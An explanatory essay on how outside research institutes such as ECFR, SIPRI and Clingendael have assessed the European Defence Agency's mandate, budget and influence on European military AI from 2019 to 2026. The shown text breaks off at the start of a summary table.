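# Think-Tank Assessments of the European Defence Agency and European Military AI

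## The European Defence Agency and the institutes that assess it

The European Defence Agency (the Agency) is the European Union body through which member states' defence ministries plan military capabilities together and run joint research. Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from sorting satellite images and scheduling repairs to steering drones. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are only one kind, though much of the public debate is about them. Since 2019, when Ulrike Franke wrote a paper on military AI for the European Council on Foreign Relations, research institutes outside the Agency have published assessments of Europe's progress with the technology. Some of these also assess the Agency's contribution.

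EU governments set up the Agency in 2004. Its statute, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), describes its original purpose as helping states improve their capabilities for crisis management, which meant missions abroad more than defending Europe. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shifted EU policy towards preparing for war in Europe, and in 2024 ministers widened the Agency's role. The European Defence Agency's *EDA and EU Military Committee deepen cooperation as Agency's role expands* (2026) lists five tasks: identifying needs that states share, driving joint research, supporting capability development, pooling demand for joint purchases, and linking defence ministries to the rest of EU policy.

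A steering board of the 27 defence ministers directs this work. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief (currently Kaja Kallas), chairs the board and is formally Head of the Agency. A chief executive, André Denk, manages the staff. The European Commission has a seat but no vote. The board normally decides by qualified majority, but a minister who cites important reasons of national policy can prevent a vote. Ministries often don't need to do this, because joining a project is voluntary.

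### Budget, staff and powers

The Agency is small. In December 2025 its board adopted a general budget of €68.6 million for 2026, up from €56.7 million the year before, according to the European Defence Agency. Of the 2026 budget, €46.8 million goes to running costs and only €12.2 million to operational work. On 17 November 2026 ministers set the 2027 budget at €78 million, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). That article puts the increase at 8.7%, which implies that the 2026 budget had risen to about €72 million since its adoption. Member states' defence budgets should come to about €454 billion in 2026, so the Agency's budget equals roughly 16 cents for every €1,000 of theirs.

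The general budget understates how much money the Agency handles, because states pay separately for the "ad hoc" projects they choose to join. Spending on those projects reached €270.5 million in 2024, more than five times the general budget that year. *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening* (Gessant, 2026) quotes Denk as saying that the Agency had 235 staff in December 2025 and would have 50 more by the end of 2026.

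With these means the Agency can bring ministries together, draw up shared plans and manage research. It has produced a capability development plan since 2008, and the 2023 edition named 22 priorities. It also conducts the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence, which runs every two years despite its name, to find projects that several states could share. The 2026 review identified eight. None is an AI project by name, although unmanned ground vehicles and a secure defence cloud would depend on AI or support it.

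The Agency cannot order a ministry to buy, fund or field anything. It also does not set national doctrine, the principles by which each force decides how to fight and what to delegate to a machine. *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), a review by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, describes how the ministers on the Agency's steering board agreed in 2007 that 35% of equipment procurement and 20% of research and technology spending should be collaborative. By 2021 the shares were about 18% and 7%. Governments had never turned the benchmarks into binding national targets, and since 2022 the Agency has not reported consistently on collaborative procurement because member states supply incomplete data.

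### The mandate in 2025 and 2026

The Agency's role is expanding, though so far more in resources and functions than in authority. In October 2025 the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, called for a stronger Agency. According to the European Defence Agency's *EU Member States consider expanding EDA’s role in defence cooperation* (2025), the ideas ministers discussed that December included making the Agency the primary decision-making body for EU-level capability development.

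The disagreement became public at the Agency's annual conference in January 2026. Kallas said the Agency "needs to lead, not just facilitate", and she wanted it to support disruptive technologies, including AI. Jens Plötner, Germany's state secretary for defence, backed a stronger Agency but said that "hard core defence will remain intergovernmental". Both remarks appear in the European Defence Agency's *Kallas presses EDA to move from support to leadership in EU defence* (2026).

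On 12 May 2026 ministers agreed to strengthen the Agency in steps over three years and endorsed the first step. According to the European Defence Agency (2026), this step covers innovation, operational experimentation (trials of new technology in military settings) and a procurement centre for services and off-the-shelf equipment. The May announcement does not repeat December's phrase about a primary decision-making body, and in it Denk stressed that member states "remain firmly in the driving seat". The first step does not let the Agency bind a ministry. Gessant reported that Denk planned to bring the two later steps, for 2027 and 2028, to the steering board in September. In November ministers agreed the larger budget for 2027.

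### The Commission, PESCO and NATO

The European Commission manages far more EU money for military technology than the Agency does. Its European Defence Fund has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, about €1 billion a year, and pays for research and development by consortia from at least three member states. The European Court of Auditors explains that the treaties leave defence policy to the member states, which generally decide by unanimity, and confine the Commission mainly to industrial policy. The Commission can therefore pay companies to develop a product together, but it cannot require an army to adopt it. The Fund's 2026 programme includes a technological challenge on AI for tactical situational awareness (European Commission, 2025).

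Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework in which 26 member states have made binding commitments to develop capabilities together. By 2025 it had produced 83 projects, 74 of which were still running. The Agency provides its secretariat jointly with the EU's diplomatic service and military staff. In *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Clapp (2025) notes that several projects under both PESCO and the Fund aim to bring AI into future military capabilities.

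Defence planners at NATO, to which 23 of the 27 EU states belong, start from common goals and scenarios, work out what the alliance needs, and divide the requirements among the allies. In the EU, by contrast, states mostly identify their own needs first, and the Agency then looks for overlaps. The defence ministry of a state in both organisations may thus develop the same system to meet both a NATO requirement and an EU priority. NATO also adopted its own AI strategy in 2021.

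Suppose a European army fields software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. The need may have appeared in both the Agency's capability plan and a NATO target. The Commission may have paid for the research and asked the Agency to manage the grant, while the governments involved registered the work under PESCO. The national ministry still wrote the requirement and signed the contract, and it could have bought an American product instead. Each of these bodies could truthfully claim a part in the result, and a study of only one would probably overstate that body's role.

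The official figures already overlap in this way. For 2025 the European Defence Agency (2026) counted 87 ad hoc projects worth €558 million, plus support to 10 PESCO projects and 42 Defence Fund projects worth over €300 million. The money for the Defence Fund projects comes from the Commission, which entrusted the Agency with administering it, so adding the two institutions' lists together counts those projects twice. The auditors also warn of overlapping responsibilities and an unclear division of competences.

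### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

Each government decides how to test purely military systems, what documentation to demand from suppliers and which decisions a human must make. International humanitarian law still applies, including the duty of most European states to review the legality of new weapons. The European Parliament has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as Clapp records, but it has no legislative power over the common security and defence policy. But the EU regulation governing the European Defence Fund rules out grants for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes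 on people.

This gap lets the Agency help ministries agree on what responsible military AI requires, but leaves it unable to enforce what they agree. Responsible military AI is developed and used in line with law, ethical principles and technical safety standards. According to Clapp, some experts expect the AI Act to influence the debate on military rules anyway. It would do so as an example, without imposing a legal duty.

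### The assessors

Six institutes produce much of the outside assessment of these questions. They aim to measure different things, which affects what each would count as progress.

| Institute | Type of body | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) | Think tank with offices in several European capitals | Capability, and Europe's standing as a power |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | Swedish-founded international research institute | Arms control |
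| International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) | Research institute with headquarters in London | Capability: forces, equipment and spending |
| Carnegie Europe | Brussels centre of the American Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Governance |
| Clingendael | Dutch institute of international relations in The Hague | Capability, chiefly through European cooperation |
| International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) | Estonian think tank in Tallinn | Capability, with Russia as the main threat |

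These are general tendencies, and individual studies can differ. Still, two researchers can assess the same forces differently and both be right. A capability analyst who finds few AI systems in service will usually report a shortfall, while an arms control researcher may be more concerned with whether the states have agreed on limits before the systems arrive.

The six institutes are also independent to varying degrees. SIPRI receives an annual grant from the Swedish government, and Clingendael does research for Dutch ministries. But none of them answers to the Agency's steering board or to any other EU institution.

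The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is an EU agency, separate from the IISS in London. Under *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014), each member state has a representative on its board, the Commission takes part, and the European External Action Service acts as the board's secretariat. That service works under the High Representative, who also heads the European Defence Agency. EUISS analysts can be critical, and their work is often well informed, but it comes from inside the system they assess. The same is true of the Parliament's research service and, to a lesser extent, the Court of Auditors, which is an EU institution but is independent of those it audits. The Court's 2026 review cites outside studies by the IISS, SIPRI and ICDS alongside those of the EUISS.

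### Three senses of influence

Studies of whether the Agency has "influence" over military AI do not always use the word in the same sense. It can mean convening states, shaping their policies or changing what their forces field, and a claim about each needs its own evidence.

Convening is the easiest to show because it leaves a record of meetings, participants and budgets. The Agency brings officials, officers and engineers from different countries into the same working group, project or trial. Its Hub for EU Defence Innovation, a platform set up in 2022 for cooperation on new technology, ran the first EU-wide operational experimentation campaign for autonomous systems, in Italy in 2025. This is solid evidence of convening, but it does not by itself show that any participant later changed a plan.

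The Agency shapes policy when a government writes a strategy, a research programme or a rule on human control differently because of the Agency's work. Similar wording in an Agency document and a national one suggests influence, but the wording of both may come from NATO or Washington. Better evidence would be a national text that cites the Agency's work as its reason, or testimony from the officials who drafted it. Ministers' agreement is not enough to show that policy will change, since the ministers who failed to meet the 2007 benchmarks had agreed to them in person.

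Changing what forces field is the most demanding sense, and the one that matters most in a war. It requires units to have the equipment, people trained to use it, and a doctrine for its use. Beyond the Horizon, a Brussels think tank, concluded from the Agency's 2025 annual report that the Agency was becoming a more capable coordinator, but that the report did not yet prove that cooperation was producing military mass or rapid delivery. Even when a new system reaches the troops, an assessor has to ask whether the ministry would have bought it without the Agency, and governments seldom publish the information needed to answer that.

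## Ulrike Franke's 2019 paper and its evidence

In December 2019 the European Council on Foreign Relations published *Not Smart Enough*, a policy brief on how Europe's largest states were approaching military AI. Franke (2019) argued that the subject suffered from a "double neglect". European governments were writing AI strategies that covered jobs, research and industry but mostly left out the armed forces. Experts on military AI wrote about the United States, China and to some extent Russia, probably because they thought Europe didn't matter much. Outsiders therefore knew little about how European forces planned to use AI, even though European companies were already building it into military systems.

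Much of this diagnosis had appeared five months earlier in *Machine politics*, Franke and Sartori's July 2019 paper on France, Germany and Italy. They found that European governments seemed willing to discuss AI-enabled autonomy in public only in the context of arms control, while defence companies were debating how to put AI into their products. The December paper replaced Italy with Britain, said more about what military AI can do, and covered two documents published in the meantime: a French military AI strategy and a position paper by the German army. Several passages on Germany are nearly identical in the two papers, so they are not independent studies that reached the same result.

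### Method and funding

Franke drew on official documents, interviews, private conversations, and reports on industry projects. She mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning. She did not say how many people she interviewed, so readers can check her use of the documents but not of the conversations. She called the result a snapshot, though she expected some national differences to last because they seemed to have deep philosophical or cultural roots.

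The London office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU), paid for the work and held an off-the-record workshop with ECFR in September 2019. In March that year, the newspaper Junge Welt reported in *Bundeswehr* (2019) that the foundation saw the German AI strategy's lack of a link to security policy as a glaring gap. Junge Welt thought the gap was smaller. The foundation therefore held one of the paper's main conclusions before the paper existed, which is a reason to check the German part closely. This is not evidence that the foundation shaped the findings, and the strategies are public.

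### Killer robots and the other uses

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and campaigners want a pre-emptive ban. Franke called this engagement laudable but complained that it had narrowed the public debate almost entirely to one extreme and controversial use of military AI.

Surveillance was Franke's most obvious counterexample. American drones had recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of video, far more than analysts could watch, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search such footage with machine learning. Software can also compare two photographs of the same place and detect changes that may indicate a hidden bomb. In logistics, AI can predict from an aircraft's sensor readings when a part will need replacing. In cyber operations, it can help both attackers and defenders, since the same methods find vulnerabilities and patch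 them.

Franke argued that most uses of AI make an existing task faster or cheaper, but that swarms of drones that move independently while coordinating with each other could allow new tactics, such as flying minefields or automated waves of attack. She also distinguished AI from autonomy. For instance, a drone might navigate by itself while a human makes every decision about targets.

The swarm example fits Franke's argument less well than the others. A swarm that attacks in automated waves could well be a lethal autonomous weapon, so the weapons debate already covers part of it. Her case is stronger for surveillance and logistics. It also applies to risks, not only benefits. She pointed out that errors from biased training data, and the difficulty of understanding how a system reached its answer, affect non-lethal systems too, and a public that discusses only killer robots will not ask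 about these problems.

Franke supported her claim that the debate on autonomous weapons had crowded out others by citing the German foreign ministry's March 2019 conference on these weapons and the work of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a Berlin think tank that had concentrated on regulating them. She did not count speeches, articles or parliamentary debates. She also wrote that no report or study had engaged with the idea that AI could give Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, new capabilities. If she meant German work in general, that was too sweeping. Sauer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, argued for regulating autonomous weapons but first described logistics, predictive maintenance, command and early crisis detection as promising uses of AI for the Bundeswehr. Mühleck (2018), in *Lebenslanges Lernen*, wrote that the German defence ministry and the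 Bundeswehr had already done some work on AI but still had to clarify how it would affect military command.

According to EUISS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), about 70 people from governments, EU institutions, universities and industry met in Brussels that June, with the Estonian and Finnish defence ministries among the organisers. They discussed satellite imagery, logistics and cyber defence, and made much the same complaint as Franke about the "killer robots" label. EEAS's *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts* records that EU defence ministers discussed AI informally in Bucharest in January and put it on their agenda in Helsinki in August. Franke credited the Helsinki initiative to Finland's presidency of the Council.

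The claim that governments avoided the subject holds for their national strategies and public statements, but much less for their discussions among themselves. Franke later drew part of this distinction in a short follow-up article, ECFR's *Europe needs a plan for AI in the military realm*, acknowledging that France and Britain had more expert work on the topic but that it had not led to a broader public debate. It is also unclear whether the weapons debate caused the silence, since governments may prefer not to discuss military plans anyway. When German MPs asked about military AI in 2019, the government classified parts of its answer, and it might have done so even without a campaign against killer robots.

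### France, Germany and Britain

France was the most open of the three. Its national AI strategy of March 2018, written by a team under the mathematician and MP Cédric Villani, made defence and security one of four priority sectors. The defence ministry announced plans to invest €100 million a year in AI research. In September 2019 it published a 34-page military AI strategy, the first by any European state, which set up several bodies to help the forces adopt the technology. Franke traced the French approach to geopolitics. The military strategy ranks the United States and China as AI "superpowers", puts France in a "second circle" with countries such as Germany, Israel and Japan, and warns repeatedly against dependence on foreign companies.

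The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) came from the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour, not the defence ministry. Franke found a single sentence on security and defence in its 47 pages, and that sentence left military research to the defence ministry. Her count may be slightly low. In questions published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Bundeswehr* (2019), MPs from the opposition party AfD cite further remarks on page 32 of the strategy, about AI's importance for the future of the Bundeswehr and about protecting the population from AI-based attacks. But they also complain that the strategy says very little on the subject.

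The German Army then published its own paper on AI. Franke dates it to October 2019, but the foreword to the second edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Land Forces* (2019), dates the original to July. The paper begins with a fictional drone company of four platoons, each with 5,000 small aircraft, then covers improvements to existing systems, new weapons, personnel and equipment management, and training. According to a note at the front, it does not reflect the defence ministry's position, and one of its authors told Franke privately that the ministry was not particularly pleased. She therefore gave it less weight than the French strategy, which announced specific measures, whereas the German Army could only suggest them. She also thought the ministry was unlikely to publish its own strategy. The ministry has since released a public version of an AI concept, BMVg (2026).

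Britain had many documents but no overall strategy. The defence ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* listed AI first among 16 strategic challenges, its research laboratory opened an AI Lab in 2018, and its in-house think tank wrote about teams of humans and machines. Some projects became known only through a freedom of information request. The national AI documents mentioned no military use except autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee criticised the government for defining these as systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Franke reported that many experts found this definition too broad, but the problem she described was that it is too narrow. Hardly any conceivable weapon would meet it, so Britain could build autonomous weapons while denying that it had any.

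These documents are good evidence of what governments were willing to say, but weaker evidence of what their forces were doing. In its June 2019 reply to the MPs, the German government listed five military research projects related to AI, among them automated battlefield reconnaissance, and a study of AI as an aid to decisions in military operations. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the defence ministry was also preparing an internal document to steer its work on AI. Germany had no separate budget line for military AI because it treated AI as part of larger projects, so there was no German figure to compare with France's €100 million, which was itself a plan and not a record of spending.

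Franke used industry to make a related point. Whatever their governments said, she concluded, companies in all three countries were developing AI-enabled systems. She listed five:

- Taranis, a British armed drone whose development seemed to have stalled after tests between 2013 and 2015
- nEUROn, a French-led combat drone that one database ranked as the most autonomous of 283 systems
- the Future Combat Air System, in which France, Germany and Spain planned to combine a crewed fighter with swarms of drones
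- Tempest, a British fighter planned with Italy for 2035
- ARTEMIS, a French platform for processing large amounts of military data

The list shows that a country's defence industry may be active even if its government is silent. It includes little on Germany, which appears only as a partner in a joint aircraft at an early stage. Franke described the drones as demonstrators and the fighters as early projects, so the list provides little evidence of what any European force could use in 2019.

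### From divergence to a Commission strategy

The policy argument in Franke's conclusion runs roughly as follows:

1. France and Germany stand at opposite ends of the European range on military AI, with Britain in between.
2. States that build a weapon together have to agree on what AI in it may do.
3. If their positions do not converge, projects such as the Future Combat Air System could run into trouble, and so could wider cooperation through PESCO and the European Defence Fund.
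4. The European Commission should therefore draft a coordinating strategy for military AI, with areas for joint work, such as sharing systems to train algorithms, and red lines on matters such as lethal autonomous weapons. Member states would reply with their own plans.

France and Germany differed more in tone than in policy. The German Army called lethal autonomous weapons undesirable "also from a military viewpoint". The German government also opposed them but did not rule out research on AI for weapons with some autonomous functions. France refused to support a ban because it did not want to give up advanced capabilities pre-emptively. But it had agreed with Germany on a compromise at the UN, a political declaration instead of a treaty, as Franke and Sartori had noted in July. The two governments had also signed a joint paper on digitalisation and AI in defence with Finland, Estonia and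 the Netherlands in May 2019, according to Fiott's *Digitalising Defence* (2020). This does not settle how much autonomy a joint fighter should have, but it suggests that the two countries were closer than their national strategies implied.

Three countries are also a small sample for a claim about Europe. Franke chose them as the three biggest European states, which is sensible for a study of industry and military power. But the comparison leaves out Finland and Estonia, which did much to bring the topic to the EU. It also leaves out Italy, where Franke and Sartori found that the defence ministry had published documents that touched on AI. Britain left the EU weeks after the paper appeared, so a Commission strategy would have covered only two of the three states she compared.

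Franke presented the danger as a possibility and named no joint project that had already failed over AI. One project on her own list is evidence against it, since France built nEUROn with Greece, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland without needing a common AI policy. But nEUROn is a demonstrator and won't be used in combat, so its partners could postpone deciding who or what selects the target. Partners building a fighter for several air forces will have to decide when they want to put it into service. Her warning is therefore plausible for weapons that partners intend to field together, but less convincing for maintenance software or image analysis, where each state can set its own rules for use.

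The proposal to put the Commission in charge is the weakest part. Franke took civilian AI as her model, where the Commission had asked all member states for national strategies by mid-2019 and at least eight had published one. Franke and Sartori had been less impressed with that effort, because several governments published their strategies before the Commission's plan came out, which may have weakened its effect. Defence is harder still because the Commission has limited powers there. Even France, the keenest of the three on military AI, counted defence in its national strategy among the sectors that were difficult to handle directly at European level, though it thought German involvement would be useful. The Commission did not take up the idea quickly either. As Fiott observed, its February 2020 white paper on AI hardly mentioned defence.

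### The Agency's absence

Franke gave the coordinating role to the Commission. Her paper does not name the European Defence Agency in the main text or in the web links at the foot of the PDF's pages, which is surprising given the Agency's mandate. The closest reference is a link to a background paper by Finland's Council presidency on digitalisation and AI in defence.

Franke almost certainly knew of the Agency. Her co-author Paola Sartori had joined it in June 2019 as a policy officer for industry engagement, according to the author note in *Machine politics*. The Agency was also preparing a map of AI technologies, according to the EUISS conference report, and Fiott noted in March 2020 that it was already studying what digitalisation meant for defence. Perhaps Franke thought this work too preliminary to mention, or wanted an institution with more money and political weight. She gave no reason,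 so the omission is not good evidence of her opinion of the Agency.

The paper's evidence about the Agency is therefore indirect. If defence ministries disagreed as much as Franke believed, the Agency, which depends on their consent, had little common ground to build on in 2019. That would help explain slow progress, but it does not show whether the Agency did what it could within those limits. SIPRI later drew on the paper in its own work on the Agency, where it can support claims about the governments the Agency serves but not about the Agency's performance.

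## Verdicts on the Agency's influence, 2020 to 2026

SIPRI published the fullest early outside account of the Agency's work on military AI in November 2020, eleven months after Franke's paper, which had left the Agency out. In *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues asked whether the EU could and should develop a common view of what responsible use means in law, ethics and technical safety. They treated the Agency as one of several bodies that might host this work, so most of the report is about what the EU should do next, and only a few pages cover what the Agency had already done.

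The report drew on desk research, background interviews and an online workshop on 8 and 9 September 2020 with scholars and practitioners from the EU, NATO and the UN's disarmament office. The Chatham House Rule applied, so speakers' remarks could be used but not attributed. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the work, which fed into Germany's presidency of the Council and the ministry's own arms control initiative. The ministry therefore had reason to welcome the conclusion that Europe could agree on standards. The report also gives far more space to reasons for a common position than to reasons against, though the ministry's interest doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

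### SIPRI's account of the Agency's work

Boulanin and colleagues wrote that the Agency had "reportedly" been developing a joint perspective on AI since 2016 and had coordinated several research projects related to AI. It had also worked on a common definition of AI, with a taxonomy and glossary, so that ministries would use terms consistently. A further document listed the areas where AI could serve the EU's capability plan. An action plan for cooperation was due to go to defence ministers in December 2020.

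Most of this information came from the Agency itself, chiefly from an issue of its magazine. Outsiders could not check it because the Agency had not published the documents. SIPRI's main criticism was of this failure to publish, which left outsiders unable to tell where member states stood on responsible use. SIPRI recommended that the ministers on the steering board allow the Agency to release what they had agreed.

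An expert at the workshop said that the Agency addressed law and ethics within individual projects rather than as a separate topic, because this kept the discussion concrete. The expert also said that defence ministers had been able to agree that humans should stay in control of AI-enabled systems. The EU had already taken that position at the United Nations in 2018, so the agreement is weak evidence that the Agency changed anyone's policy.

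The workshop also heard that, by the Agency's count, only three member states had written a national strategy on military AI, and only France had published its own. This figure needs care because SIPRI got it from an unnamed EU expert and did not identify the other two states. The low count might mean that the Agency had failed to prompt ministries to act, or that ministries had given it very little to coordinate. SIPRI's own survey of legal reviews is more reliable. It found that 11 member states appeared to have a formal process for checking whether new weapons are lawful, and that five had published details.

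SIPRI wanted the Agency to extend its capability work explicitly to law and ethics. It proposed that experts discuss legal compliance, ethics and safety in several EU bodies. Lawyers would meet in a Council working party on international law, for example, and the Agency would be the main venue for talks on safety. States would also ask the Agency to convene national experts to examine how the European Commission's civilian guidelines on trustworthy AI might apply to armed forces, and then propose European principles.

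The case for this is that partners in a joint project need compatible rules, and that 27 states can agree on them more easily than the 125 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Agency's project-by-project method, by contrast, lets engineers test a rule against a real system. But states outside a project learn little from it, and two projects may end up with different rules.

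### The action plan

The European Defence Agency finished its "Artificial Intelligence in Defence Action Plan" on time, or nearly so. According to its *Annual Report 2020*, the Agency completed the plan at the end of that year to identify ways for member states to develop military AI together. A research agenda was to follow as a basis for later projects. The Agency's *Annual Report 2024* lists the plan's areas of work as a taxonomy, an EU-wide data space, trusted AI and standardisation.

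Several AI projects began in 2020. One used AI to harden radar and communications against electronic warfare, and another, with the European Space Agency, dealt with terrain-based navigation in unknown environments. The plan was not ready until the end of that year, so these projects cannot count as its results.

Outside reactions to this early work concerned meetings more than the plan itself. Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence* reported that more than 230 experts from 20 member states had attended an online event in September 2020, and called AI "promising territory" for the Agency. The article reads much like a press release. *European Defence Agency is Ready to Pursue Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2021), from Finabel, a Brussels organisation through which European armies cooperate, was more cautious than its title suggests.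 It noted that experts from every member state had attended a workshop that June, but that the EU had hardly reached consensus on regulating military AI.

Finabel also wrote that many states were strictly opposed to AI in defence, which is probably too strong. Germany, for instance, opposed lethal autonomous weapons while funding other military AI research. Both articles support the claim that the Agency could bring the right people together, at least by video call.

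### The white paper on trustworthy AI

The closest thing to SIPRI's proposal came four and a half years later, in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper on how to build, test and use military AI that people can justifiably trust. The paper is dated 9 May 2025, although the Agency gives the end of 2024 as the publication date in its annual report. The working group submitted the text to defence ministries for approval on 9 December 2024 and the Agency released it publicly the following spring, which probably explains the difference.

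About 70 experts did the analysis, mainly as volunteers. The paper uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, even though the Act exempts purely military systems, and adds defence concerns such as doctrine and an enemy who fights back. The chapter on law uses scenarios in which users describe a mission, identify which rules apply, and only then ask whether AI is suitable. Other chapters cover technical standards, testing, human factors and ethics.

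The section on assurance is among the more useful parts. Engineers normally try to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it, but this is harder with AI because testers cannot foresee every situation. The group therefore expects more reliance on runtime assurance, safeguards that monitor the system while it operates and intervene when something goes wrong. It recommends research on runtime assurance for whole swarms of drones, a European repository of AI risks in defence, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI for military use, and a shared database of "sovereign" AI technologies that the Agency would maintain.

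The white paper's quality is uneven. A passage on systems that must meet both civilian and military rules consists of five short notes, two of them questions. Another passage treats enemy deception, such as painting tanks pink to confuse image recognition, as "a very remote concern" while AI still struggles with basic tasks. In 2020, by contrast, Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI had argued that military AI needs high safety standards even in logistics, because an intelligent enemy will deliberately look for weaknesses. SIPRI's argument is stronger, and the white paper partly supports it elsewhere by calling for runtime safeguards against adversarial attacks.

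The paper covers all three of SIPRI's subjects, and its proposed risk repository would draw on the checklist that came out of the Commission's civilian guidelines. But it describes the work as part of the Agency's own action plan, so the resemblance doesn't prove that SIPRI influenced it. The membership also differs from what SIPRI had in mind. Of the 16 named authors, ten work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and only three for defence ministries, those of Italy and Romania. That mix is sensible for engineering advice but poor for settling what governments should permit.

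SIPRI's complaint about secrecy is now somewhat less justified, because the white paper is unclassified and links to a public taxonomy of defence technology with a chapter on AI. The European Defence Agency concedes in the paper that the taxonomy had so far included little on trustworthy AI.

*White paper*, an article by the German security company infodas, calls the paper a "true milestone", but one of the paper's listed contributors works for infodas. The studies that Clingendael and the Greek institute ELIAMEP published later in 2025 recommend a larger role for the Agency or its innovation hub but do not discuss the paper.

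The paper shows that the Agency has enough influence to bring companies, researchers and some ministries together to write 100 pages. It states that its recommendations do not bind member states, but says that some are expected to feed into a second version of the action plan.

### Clingendael on connecting existing weapons

In *ReArm Europe* (June 2025), Erik Stijnman approached the Agency from the opposite direction, starting with what European forces could use in a war before 2030. He is a serving Dutch army officer on secondment to Clingendael, so he writes for an outside institute but belongs to one of the ministries that the Agency serves.

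Stijnman starts from a warning by the head of Dutch military intelligence that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO before 2030. Much of the equipment Europe is now ordering will arrive after that date, so he argues that the quickest gain must come from weapons that forces already have. AI can provide it by connecting air defence, artillery, drones and ammunition supply into one system. Stijnman calls this a "disruptive effect" because it changes how the components work together, with little change to the components themselves. He would leave generative AI, which might draft battle plans for a commander, until after 2030.

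Connecting weapons in this way requires interoperability, meaning that different forces' equipment, procedures and organisations can work together. Stijnman doubts that companies can arrange this alone, since each is responsible for its own products. He thinks someone outside industry has to coordinate, and names the Agency as a body that should help.

Stijnman's main evidence comes from Ukraine, which combines a cloud-based network called DELTA with small AI models trained for particular equipment such as drones. Before 2022, Ukrainian forces needed 12 to 48 hours to identify and engage a new target. By 2025, according to Stijnman, they needed 3 to 15 minutes, which is at least 48 times faster.

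Stijnman gives no source for the times and does not separate AI's contribution from that of the network, the drones or three years of practice. The example is good evidence for connecting weapons but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. Ukraine also had a single government, and he accepts that it took an existential war to force the change. That makes it harder to expect the same from 27 ministries in peacetime.

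He also doesn't explain why the Agency should do this rather than NATO. The page he cites on DELTA is NATO's account of the system at an alliance interoperability exercise, so a forum for part of this work already exists. To make the case for the Agency, he would have to identify something it has that NATO lacks, perhaps its link to EU research money.

The alert mentions the Agency only once, in a recommendation in its last paragraph, and does not examine any of the Agency's projects or assess its past performance. The summary on the institute's website, Clingendael's *ReArm Europe* (2025), is even more cautious, stating that the Agency "could" play a role where the full text has "should". The summary also confuses the main distinction by recommending AI as a disruptive "technology" in the short term, which Stijnman wanted to postpone.

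If the Agency did what Stijnman asks, it would influence what forces can do in battle. For now, his study shows only that one informed officer considers the Agency a suitable coordinator.

### The Hub for EU Defence Innovation

The Hub for EU Defence Innovation is probably the Agency's best chance of moving technology towards soldiers. Ministers approved it on 17 May 2022, according to the European Defence Agency's *HEDI 2.0* (2026). The Hub runs innovation prizes, pays for demonstrations and organises field trials. In December 2025, Lappas argued in *Adapting, not copying*, a policy brief for ELIAMEP in Athens, that the Hub was well placed for this work but almost powerless without a dedicated budget. Lappas counted only three contracts from its efforts in 2023 and 2024.

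The proposed model is the US Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon created in 2015 to bring in commercial technology. The unit offers flexible funding for prototypes, and a company whose prototype succeeds can get a production contract without competing again. According to Lappas, the unit has funded 450 prototypes, and the Pentagon has bought successful ones worth $1.7 billion. But the unit cannot fund companies for long, so a small firm may still struggle if no military order follows.

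Lappas does not expect the EU to match the American unit's budget of about $1 billion, but asks for a predictable budget for the Hub, or at least a larger share of the Agency's. Lappas also recommends that the Agency sign framework contracts, which fix terms in advance so that any ministry can order a successful product, and that the Hub include Ukraine because it has many innovative start-ups.

The count of three contracts may be too low. The European Defence Agency reported one major contract in 2024 for using AI in war games about air and missile defence, and seven more with companies supplying test platforms for a trial of autonomous logistics. Lappas may have counted only contracts that began with an innovation prize. Even eight contracts in a year would be few compared with the American total, so the criticism still holds.

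The brief also leaves out what the Hub did in 2025. According to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 108 experts from 22 countries, including Ukraine, took part in the logistics trial at two Italian army sites near Rome. Ukraine therefore had some part in the Hub's work before Lappas asked for its inclusion. The trial produced a guide to help ministries buy autonomous logistics systems. The Hub also tested AI decision support for air and missile defence with potential users.

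More money would probably help, but the Hub would still serve 27 ministries that can each decline, while the Pentagon's unit serves one department that can buy what it has tested. Framework contracts are a reasonable answer, and the Agency has experience with them. Its previous satellite communications contract had a ceiling of €77.5 million, and the 2024–2028 contract allows €250 million. Ministries evidently order through the Agency when the service is standard and they already want it. An unfamiliar AI product is harder to sell this way, because each force may need to change its training and doctrine before using it.

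Ministers moved in the direction Lappas proposed in May 2026, when they endorsed a procurement centre for the Agency.

### The verdicts by type of influence

Beyond the Horizon, a Brussels institute, regarded the Agency as an increasingly capable coordinator but was harsher about its priorities. It objected that the Agency lists priorities in every military domain, which lets governments avoid hard choices, and it saw little evidence that states would give up national autonomy for a coherent European force. This criticism applies to the governments at least as much as to the Agency, since ministers approve the list.

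The table sorts the outside verdicts by the kind of influence they concern. It labels recommendations as recommendations, because a proposal that the Agency should do something is not evidence that the Agency has done it.

| Study | Convening | Shaping policy | Changing what forces field |
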